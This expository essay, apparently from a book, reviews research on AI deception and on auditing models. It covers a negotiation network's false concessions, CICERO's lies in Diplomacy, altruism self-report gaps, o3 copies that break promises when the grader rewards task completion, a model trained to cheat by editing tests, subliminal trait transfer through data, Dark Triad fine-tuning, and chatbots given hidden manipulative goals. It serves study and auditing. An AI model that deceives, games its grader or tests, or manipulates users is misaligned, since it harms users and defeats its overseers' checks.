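Training for reward can produce false generosity even when the people in the data were mostly honest. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), at Facebook's AI laboratory, reported an early case in *Deal or No Deal?*. They recorded 5,808 text conversations in which two people divided a set of books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, totalling 10 points for the set, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

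The researchers first trained a network to predict what people wrote. It was fluent but compromised too readily. They then had it practise against a fixed copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it scored. They also had it plan each message by drafting 10 candidates, simulating the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sending the one with the highest expected score.

In one negotiation with a person, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the network, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. Its first offer left the person only the ball. When the person refused, its next offer gave up the books as well and kept only the hats. The person accepted and scored 6, while the network still scored the maximum of 10 because the books it conceded had no value to it. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this, but they did not count them or compare them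 with the imitator's behaviour. A habit of opening with a large demand could also explain this example.

The researchers describe the people in their data as generally honest, so the network trained to imitate them would rarely have produced a deceptive message by itself. The planning system took candidate messages from that network and, because it aimed to win, chose the one expected to earn the most points.

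The network also often began a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations, messages beginning with "Deal" usually came at the end, and the other person rarely kept negotiating. The simulated partner had learned this pattern, so the trick seemed likely to work in simulation, but real people found it frustrating.

Tough bargaining in general worked much better on simulated partners than on people:

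| Network | Average score against the imitator | Average score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Trained for points, with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent. The network trained to score points did better when it reached a deal, but it lost enough deals to cancel out the gain. In this case, the network had learned its tactics from simulated people, and real people punished those tactics by refusing to agree.

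### CICERO's promises

The board game Diplomacy offers more opportunities for deceit. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private and form alliances, but nothing forces them to keep their promises, and only one can win outright. In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, an AI system that played the full game in English. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

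CICERO had separate components for dialogue and planning. Its language model was trained on human players' messages. The planning component used human games and practice against itself to predict what each player would do, and looked for strong moves that were close to human play. The language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would weaken CICERO's position, for example by warning a player of an attack.

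Meta's researchers also tried to make CICERO honest. They trained its language model on what they called a "truthful" subset of the human messages, and trained it to write messages that reflected CICERO's planned moves. They described the result as "largely honest and helpful". Park and colleagues examined transcripts of CICERO's games and dispute this description in *AI Deception*.

In the most serious example from Park and colleagues, CICERO played France. It agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then assured England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had made the plan before it reassured England, so Park and colleagues argue that the betrayal can't be explained by a later change of plan. CICERO won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

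A broken pact is easier to explain without a plan to deceive. CICERO replanned its moves each turn, so a promise could be accurate when made and false a turn later. In one game, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to, and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it first. The filters could also have encouraged deception by omission, since a message that left out an attack was more likely to get through than one that revealed it. But the promise to England was more than an omission. The transcripts don't show which moves the language model had been given when it wrote that message, so they can't establish which component was responsible.

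Another lie probably came straight from human data. When a player asked CICERO where it had been during ten minutes offline, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Nothing in CICERO's planning required the lie, but human players have presumably made many such excuses. Park and colleagues point out that the lie may still have helped CICERO by making it seem human.

A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that CICERO deceived people less than they deceived each other. The researchers ran two dozen games between people and CICERO, and asked players to mark messages they thought were lies. CICERO won nearly every game, but it was less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell which player it was.

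Conversation doesn't seem to have been the main source of CICERO's strength either. The researchers ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO, with only three able to send messages. The most useful kind of communication gained a copy an estimated 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8. Messages may matter more against people than against other copies, because a well-timed appeal can sway people.

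This doesn't contradict the transcripts, because a system can lie sometimes and still lie less than experienced Diplomacy players. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute the difference to AI's difficulty with deception and persuasion, but Meta's honesty training may also have helped. Either way, CICERO is not an example of amplified human deceit, because it lied less than the people it learned from, even though they lied a lot and it was trying to win a game that rewards lying.

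### What 24 models claimed and chose

Language models can also overstate their own generosity. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) tested 24 models with three measures adapted from psychology.

The word association test asked models to sort 32 words into "self-interest" and "other-interest". The score adds the share of positive words sorted as other-interest to the share of negative words sorted as self-interest, then subtracts 1. A model that sorted 15 of the 16 positive words and 14 of the 16 negative words this way would score 0.94 + 0.88 − 1, or about 0.81. The 24 models averaged 0.87. But the words included "generous", "selfless", "greedy" and "self-serving", so a completely selfish system that knew what the words meant would also score close to 1. Psychologists who give the original test to people measure response times, which have no real equivalent here.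 Andric accepts that the scores reflect associations between words and not unconscious attitudes.

The second measure was a set of 17 dilemmas with two options each, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it, or spending a free Saturday resting or helping a neighbour move. Models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time on average. For the third measure, models rated their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average was 5.65, which Andric converted to 77.5% by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. The paper's main result is the difference of 11.9 percentage points, which Andric calls a "virtue signaling gap".

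| Model | Claimed altruism | Altruistic choices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.3% | 56.2% | +33.0 |
| Mistral Large | 92.2% | 72.9% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 70.8% | +2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 85.4% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 62.5% | −17.3 |
| Average of 24 models | 77.5% | 65.6% | +11.9 |

The subtraction is doubtful because the two percentages measure different things. An average of 5.65 out of 7 means that a model mostly agreed with statements about valuing and encouraging altruism. It does not predict that the model will choose the altruistic option in 77.5% of a given set of dilemmas. One statement says that the model usually encourages small favours that help a lot. A model could fully agree with this and still advise someone not to give away all their money. If the dilemmas had been about holding doors open, nearly every model would have chosen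 the altruistic option, and most of their self-ratings would have looked too low.

Comparisons between models are more informative, since the same conversion applies to all of them. Grok 4 Fast claimed more altruism than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but chose it far less often, and this would be true however the scale was converted. Across the 24 models, those that claimed more altruism tended to choose it somewhat more often (correlation 0.36), but with so few models this could be a coincidence.

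The dilemmas also have problems. In a pilot study that included a balanced option, every model chose it every time. Andric then removed it to force a decision, so the 65.6% only describes what models choose when that option is unavailable. Some of the supposedly selfish options may also be good advice. In one dilemma, the choice is between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help, and an untrained swimmer who goes in may drown too.

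To discourage evasive answers, the prompts also told the models that they were advising a friend, so someone else would bear the loss from a generous choice, as in the collective action problems in Cheung and colleagues' study. Many of the self-report statements are also about giving advice, which makes the comparison fairer than it first appears, but it still doesn't compare a model's self-reported generosity with what the model itself gives up.

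An older experiment offered models something to lose, by having them divide tokens that paid for the use of their own services. Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, ran these dictator games with four OpenAI models in December 2022. They first checked whether each model would take as many tokens as it could when nobody else was affected. Only the most advanced, text-davinci-003, usually did so, in 92% of trials. It then shared a median of about 22% with the experimenter, 24% with a charity and 32% to 36% with other AI models. The first check matters because giving away something you don't want isn't generous, as with the books in the haggling game, but taking the larger number doesn't prove that a model values tokens.

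Two later studies support the idea that models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used questions designed around how language models behave, and found that the answers barely tracked people's ratings of the same models. The paper suggests that later training teaches models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between stated values and choices, both in ten models and in 47 people. Models could therefore have copied part of the mismatch from humans, or that part could be a common result of comparing questionnaires with choices.

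### Whom the help is for

A model can be as generous as it claims and still be helpful for the wrong reason. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model that tries to serve users and one that tries to please the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what models believed users and the grader each wanted.

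They started with trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader preferred single quotation marks and users preferred double. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each copy used the style the grader preferred in its training documents, the model was serving the grader.

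A model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, so the documents set the two against each other. They described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so that the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents because a capable model may suspect a test if the preferences are simply stated in a prompt. One model given such a prompt produced an answer that looked loyal to users, but its stated reason for siding with them was that graders would reward it.

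To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right target in most cases, but on three of the four tests the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tried the method on a version whose training by Redwood Research, another safety group, had taught it to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one matter of style, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating one by 86.

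The main experiment used four saved copies of o3 from different stages of a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. Later copies sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set these other parties against each other, the models' preferences changed much less. This suggests the later copies hadn't just become better at absorbing the documents.

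The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish its task. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting honesty and the other wanting the task completed. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

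| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy almost always kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and usually broke it otherwise. Someone who saw only the 9% figure would think the copy was trustworthy. In one attempt, the model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, worked out that the grader would check whether the tests passed, and described its own plan as deception before carrying it out. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar difference between the copies.

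These results come from a single training run, and they don't show how the finished o3 would behave after safety training. Most of the tasks were short, and using the quotation marks the grader favours does users little harm. The fine-tuning might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between the documents can't explain why the same documents had more effect later in training, which seems right.

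The grader in these experiments was an automated program, but training on human approval raises the same question. A chatbot that has learned to flatter users may be seeking high ratings rather than trying to help them. Nobody could tell which from its polite answers alone, because both aims often lead to the same words.

### Telling deception from error

Deceptive altruism in the behavioural sense includes accidental mismatches between generous words and actions. The cause still matters, because retraining a model to describe itself accurately won't help if it is generous only when that earns a reward. Three explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change one thing at a time:

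| Change | Inconsistency | Poor self-knowledge | Deceptive altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the questions | The mismatch changes size or direction | The mismatch remains | The mismatch remains |
| Show the model its past choices | No steady effect | Its claims become more accurate | Its claims stay generous if they still bring a benefit |
| Remove the benefit of looking generous | No steady effect | No steady effect | The generous appearance fades |

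The last change is the most revealing. In the experiment with €3,000, fewer people gave exactly €500 when recipients could detect the deception. The late copy of o3 largely stopped keeping its promise when it believed that honesty no longer earned a reward. This is strong evidence that its honesty depended on the reward, but the experiment didn't test generosity. To do that, researchers could repeat it with documents about whether the grader rewards giving something up to help others.

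Andric made none of these changes, so the study can't distinguish between the explanations. Poor self-knowledge fits the results at least as well as deception, and the mismatched scales could account for much of the average gap. Andric says "overconfidence" refers to a difference in outputs and is not evidence of intent. A better version would have models predict their own answers to the same dilemmas.

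Researchers could vary how much the books are worth to the haggling network. If it asked for them just as often when it would lose out by giving them up, its opening demand was probably a habit, but if it asked for them mainly when they were useless to it, the false concession was a tactic. They could also compare each of CICERO's promises with the moves it was planning when it wrote the message.

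The explanations can also overlap. Suppose that raters prefer models that describe themselves as caring, and training makes such descriptions a fixed habit. The model would then keep describing itself as caring even when this brought no reward, so the test would suggest poor self-knowledge, although the false claim arose because it was once rewarded. Researchers could discover this only by comparing copies of the model from before and after the training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

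## Why ordinary bias tests miss these problems

An ordinary bias test puts a fixed list of questions to a model, scores the answers, and compares the average scores for different groups of people or different wordings. *Bias in AI systems* describes one such test, the Parity Benchmark, which has 350,000 English prompts with responses, in 14 categories of stereotype. Five US crowdworkers rate each response on a four-point scale, and each category's score is the average of its ratings. The score measures how often raters noticed a stereotype, but not whether anyone would be harmed.

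A good score on an ordinary bias test is weak evidence that a model is safe. The chatbot that learned to mistreat 2% of its simulated users did slightly better on standard tests than before, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update passed release tests that didn't cover sycophancy.

### Rejecting a stereotype but acting on it

GPT-4 did very well on older bias tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked it questions about people that the text didn't give enough information to answer, and it correctly said so 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when the researchers asked it to invent a married couple, Julia and Ben, running one workshop on weddings and another on management, it tended to assign the weddings workshop to Julia and the management workshop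 to Ben.

To look for such patterns systematically, they adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. In their version, the model writes one of two labels after each word in a shuffled list. The scoring works as in Andric's altruism test, and a score of 0 means no bias. In one reply, GPT-4 labelled five of seven sciences "boy" and five of seven humanities "girl", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which gives the maximum of 1.

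The researchers tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them. The larger models tended to show more bias. They then had the models make decisions about two people at once, and again found bias on 19 stereotypes, though it was weaker. For example, GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a White candidate for an executive's.

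Asking about one person at a time hides some of this bias. In a preprint of the same research, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science, and always agreed that they should study humanities. A model can approve of both subjects when asked about each separately, but it has to choose who gets which when it must assign two people to different workshops. The yes-or-no questions still revealed some bias, as GPT-4 agreed to give someone an unfavourable role 85% of the time if they belonged to a marginalised group and 59% if they didn't.

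One weakness of the word test is that a model that has to label every word may treat the task as a puzzle about common associations, and "black" and "dark" have negative uses in English that have nothing to do with race. Bai and colleagues don't want every model to score zero, since a model that can't recognise stereotypes might be worse at avoiding them. They did find that the associations went with biased decisions. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, a one-point increase in its association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But doing the tasks together may have encouraged the model to repeat its earlier pairings.

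Research on dialect had already found a similar gap. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models showed covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. Gupta reports in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* that the models produced words such as "brilliant" and "intelligent" when researchers asked about Black people, but "suspicious" and "ignorant" when the input used the dialect without mentioning race. Hofmann and colleagues describe these covert stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments had recorded in people, which would make them a case of bias amplification.

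Human monitoring curbed language models' overt racism but had no effect on their dialect bias, according to the University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. A test of overt racism would have recorded only the improvement, which could mislead a developer. The newest model tested was GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, so the findings may not apply to current models.

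The gap between what models say and what they do also appeared in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model, as *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found. Reasoning before answering can narrow it. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the word test to models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 stereotypes on which earlier models had shown consistent bias:

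| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning helped most with the stereotype linking race and guilt, and least with words for skin tone, which have many innocent uses. It did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative associations of the word "cause". This suggests that reasoning helps some models recognise a stereotype they have been trained to avoid, but leaves the underlying associations in place. If so, a model could still act on a stereotype if the stereotype is harder to recognise, or if a company switches reasoning off to save money.

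### Averages and rare victims

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, and it mistreats 90% of them but nobody else. It then mistreats 1.8% of all users (0.02 × 0.9). If a tester reads 100 conversations with randomly chosen users, the chance that none shows the fault is 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 16%. More often the tester will find one, two or three cases, which are easy to dismiss as occasional mistakes. If the tester instead read 100 conversations with vulnerable users, about 90 would show the fault.

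The problem gets worse as the vulnerable group gets smaller:

| Vulnerable users | Users mistreated overall | Chance that 100 random conversations show no case | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 16% | 165 |
| 0.5% | 0.45% | 64% | 665 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 91% | 3,328 |

For a chatbot with 100 million users, the last row would still mean 90,000 people mistreated.

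Reading more conversations makes a tester more likely to find a case, but it doesn't show who is at risk. In the first row, 1,000 random conversations would contain about 18 cases. A chatbot that failed 1.8% of all its users at random would produce the same number, and a developer who tolerated a 2% failure rate would release either one. Random failures expose every user to a small risk, whereas the targeted failures would almost certainly affect 2% of users and pose no risk to the other 98%.

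These figures also assume that the tester samples real conversations. A fixed list of questions may contain nothing that identifies a user as vulnerable, as was true of the tests given to the chatbot that targeted gullible users. The expected number of cases is then zero, however long the list is.

Averaging can also cancel out biases that run in opposite directions. Most of the biases that Bai and colleagues found disadvantaged a marginalised group, but the models favoured gay people over straight people. A test that combined all the groups into one score would subtract one bias from the other. Scoring each group separately avoids this, but only for the groups the designers thought to include, and designers rarely include people who trust a chatbot too much.

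### Traits hidden in training data

A developer might try to avoid these problems by checking the training data as well as the finished model. But data can pass on a trait without containing any visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the method:

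1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says owls.

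The instruction evidently affects the teacher's choice of numbers, but researchers disagree about how this affects the student. One proposal is that making "owl" more likely inside a model also makes certain numbers more likely, and the student learns the link in reverse. Another is that the student learns an internal substitute for the missing instruction. The signal seems to lie in a few places where teachers with different preferences would continue the sequence differently. A person reading the numbers couldn't spot these places.

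The effect depends heavily on how developers train the student. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned students on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When they adjusted all of the student's parameters, it named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they left those parameters alone and trained a very small set of extra ones, as Centaur's developers did on a larger scale, the figure was 87%. The researchers suggest that a student with few trainable parameters has less room to memorise individual sequences, so it learns a simpler change that accounts for many of them at once, which may be a preference for cats. Memorising is also harder with 500,000 different sequences, and students trained on that many picked up the preference even when all their parameters were adjusted. The same data can therefore seem harmless in one developer's tests but pass on a trait in another's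 product.

A bias test could also miss a trait completely if its prompt differs from the one used in training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in about 98% of its answers about favourite animals. This fell to 13% with no system prompt, and to less than 1% with a prompt that correctly introduced it as Qwen. The untrained model's rate was 9%.

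Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of training only a few extra parameters (a method called LoRA). Feng and colleagues' results with more data count against that, but the effect is still unreliable. Nief and colleagues didn't find it in Llama 3.1, and Morgulis and Hewitt report in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) that the usual subliminal learning method worked in only one of four models. That method also failed to pass on a more complex idea, that AI is superior to humans. Transfer between different base models seems to be weak.

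Even asking a model directly about a preference can fail to reveal it. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher model's favourite when responding to everyday requests, such as writing a short story.

Real human ratings can also carry a hidden trait if someone selects them for it. Feng and colleagues tested a method that takes pairs of answers in which people preferred one, and measures how much the instruction "You really love owls" would shift a model towards the preferred answer. Suppose the model is twice as likely to give that answer as the other without the instruction, and three times as likely with it. The pair's score is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. The researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained the same model on them, without the instruction. With some training settings,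 the model then mentioned owls more often in its stories. An auditor who checked the ratings one by one would find nothing false, because the trait comes from which ratings the researchers kept.

Some traits are hard to see in the training data but still detectable. In another variant, the teacher answered ordinary questions while favouring, for example, the United Kingdom, and researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. The student still picked up the preference, but later work found subtle traces of it in the remaining answers, which people and language models could often identify.

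Most of these experiments involve simple preferences, such as a harmless taste for owls. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that violent tendencies can also pass between models through data that never mentions violence. It remains unclear whether more complicated habits, such as flattering users who seem insecure, could spread the same way.

### Learning from a personality questionnaire

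A bias test also applies only to the version of the model tested. Companies often fine-tune a model for their own purposes, and a small amount of training can change it a great deal. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models antisocial traits by training them on answers to personality questionnaires. The Dark Triad is psychologists' name for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people strategically).

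The researchers paired each statement in a questionnaire with the answer that would indicate the trait most strongly, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". They reworded some statements so that half the answers were of each kind, which meant that a model couldn't succeed just by agreeing with everything. The training set for Machiavellianism had only 36 statements. They trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, then gave them a different questionnaire, some moral dilemmas and a task in which lying would earn them more at another player's expense. These are the averages for the seven models:

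| Measure | Before training | After Machiavellian training |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism on the new questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 |
| Endorses harm that breaks a moral rule and isn't justified by its results | 22% | 54% |
| Endorses harm that breaks a moral rule but has better results | 50% | 71% |
| Lies for its own gain | 34% | 48% |

None of the training examples told the models to lie or approve of harm. Lulla and colleagues conclude that models already contain such personalities, learned from human writing, and that a little training can activate them. They also suggest that safety training may suppress these traits without removing them. Thirty-six statements could hardly teach a model from scratch how a manipulative person behaves, which supports the first conclusion. Training on the opposite answers shifted the questionnaire scores the other way, so the models seem able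 to adopt more than one kind of character.

The models didn't acquire the traits very precisely. Those trained to be psychopathic or narcissistic also scored highest on Machiavellianism, and the effects varied a lot between models. The trained models were also less generally useful, because they had overfitted to short answers in a fixed format. It is therefore uncertain whether they would manipulate anyone in a real conversation.

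The researchers also didn't give the trained models an ordinary bias test, so nobody knows whether they would have passed one. The study does show that results from before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards. A questionnaire detected the change when the researchers gave it to the trained models, so a company could catch a shift like this by repeating a simple test. Few companies would train a chatbot on a psychopathy questionnaire. A more realistic worry is training on messages from unusually pushy sales staff, but this study doesn't show whether that would have a similar effect.

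### What simple tests do well

Simple tests are cheap, and anyone can repeat them with the same questions after each update or on a competitor's model. They are also good at finding the biases they were designed to find. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 language models by having them complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some of the models with further training, produced completions that clearly favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others. It would have been hard to test so many models through long conversations.

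The word association test is itself a fixed set of prompts with an average score. Using a different task, not a more elaborate one, allowed it to detect biases that older tests had missed. It also takes few resources to run, so Apsel and Jones could repeat it 50 times for each stereotype, with and without reasoning, and see which models improved.

A poor score on a simple test is usually worth acting on, even if a good score proves little. Some testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update despite its favourable results, and a short, fixed test of sycophancy might have given them a number to support those doubts.

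## Audits that could find them

An auditor starts from a suspected fault and looks where evidence of it is most likely to be. For the faults in the earlier cases, that evidence could be in how people react to a system, in the ratings used to train it, or in how the model behaves when its circumstances change. Each kind of audit needs different access and can miss different problems.

### Effects on people

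Manipulation succeeds only if it changes what someone believes or does, so the most direct audit is to have volunteers talk to a chatbot and measure those changes. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine experiments of this kind on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some considered a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Others divided an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two health supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

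- **Cards:** they read six short cards that argued for one side.
- **Hidden goal:** they chatted with Gemini for at least five turns. It had secret instructions to argue for one side, but also instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- **Hidden goal and tactics:** they chatted with a version that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

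Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The funds, supplements and charities were invented, as the researchers explained at the end.

These are the shares of people who changed sides, among those who had started out against the side that the cards or the chatbot argued for:

| Topic | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
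|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investments, both chatbots changed significantly more minds than the cards did, but the two chatbots did not differ significantly from each other. On supplements, only the chatbot with manipulative tactics beat the cards. Tactics also helped with investors who were neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way. The chatbot with manipulative tactics moved 49% of them at least halfway to the extreme, compared with 42% for the chatbot with only a hidden goal and 17% for the cards.

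People's actions changed less than their opinions. In the policy experiments, 34% of those who read the cards signed a petition for the side being argued, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the chatbots. The chatbots had no significant effect on donations or on what people did about the supplements.

The researchers also had an AI judge check every chatbot reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other, but the two chatbots were about equally persuasive. Counting manipulative tactics shows how often a model attempts to manipulate people, but doesn't reliably predict whether those attempts will succeed.

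People were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. A chatbot might appeal to guilt because the other person isn't changing their mind, so these correlations don't show that guilt backfires.

The judge was also unreliable on hard cases. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time on examples chosen to be difficult. On a small sample of the difficult examples, experts barely agreed with the judge, and agreed with the ordinary labellers no more often than chance. Such errors could hide a real link between particular tactics and success. The comparison between the two chatbots is more reliable, because the researchers knew which one they had told to manipulate.

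The chatbots could also change people's minds with good arguments rather than manipulation, which may be why the one with fewer tactics did so well. In finance, people may have understood the funds better after asking questions about them.

Results from one topic or country did not reliably predict results from others. The supplement cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other people. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants changed their opinions less but were more willing to act.

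Simulated people were also a poor guide to results with real people. When language models played the participants, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies from the chatbot told to use them and 22.3% of replies from the other chatbot, both more than double the rates with real people. A chatbot told only to help the simulated participant decide used them in 1.9% of replies. Some of the increase may be due to harsher instructions, since the researchers could let the chatbot go further when no real people were involved.

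A smaller trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also found that giving a manipulative assistant extra tactics made little difference. The researchers, mainly at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, presented 233 people with three imaginary decisions each, about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. People rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. One tried to help them, one had a hidden aim of steering them to a harmful option, and one had the same kind of aim plus a set of tactics from psychology.

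| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best purchase | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to a harmful emotional response | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best emotional response | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden aim. The effect size in the results section fits the figures in the table.

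Most participants didn't seem to notice the manipulation. In every group, at least three-quarters called their assistant helpful. For purchases, 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also used tactics. The tactics seem to have made the assistant easier to spot without making it more effective. The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have suspected one. Even so, a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably miss this kind of manipulation.

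Both studies gave the AI its hidden goal, so they show what a model can do when told to influence people, not whether training has given it such a goal. To find that out, an auditor would have to test a product as sold. OpenAI, for example, could have randomly assigned volunteers to the old or new version of GPT-4o and measured their decisions as well as their ratings.

Such a trial could still miss harm to a small group. The DeepMind policy experiments had roughly 500 people in each condition who started out on the opposite side. In a trial of that size, winning over every member of a vulnerable 2% would raise the share who switched sides by at most 2 percentage points, a difference that random variation could easily mask. An auditor would need to recruit vulnerable people deliberately, which is ethically difficult. Sabour and colleagues instead screened out people whose health put them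 at risk of distress.

### Preferences in the training data

An audit of ratings can find a problem before anyone trains a model on them. It works best if the auditor can give the raters new questions. The basic method is to show raters two answers that differ, as far as possible, only in the suspected feature.

To check for a preference for agreement, an auditor could write two answers of the same length and tone to the question of whether antibiotics cure a cold, one saying yes and the other no. Half of the raters, chosen at random, see the question from a user who doubts that antibiotics work, and the other half from a user who is sure they do. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the correct answer when the user is doubtful, but only 65% do when the user is sure. The answers are the same in both cases, so the 15-point drop comes from the user's belief. In the usual reward model, the correct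 answer's lead in score would fall from ln(80/20), or 1.39, to ln(65/35), or 0.62.

Most raters in this example still prefer the truth, so a simple count of wins would make the ratings look sound. Changing the user's belief also distinguishes raters who prefer agreement from raters who prefer one side of the argument. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can favour agreement with users on both sides of the same issue.

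An auditor can use their theory to measure bias across many pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. For each pair, let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. The measure of bias is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all pairs. If this average is positive and the reward model fits the raters' preferences perfectly, agreeing answers will get more reward on average.

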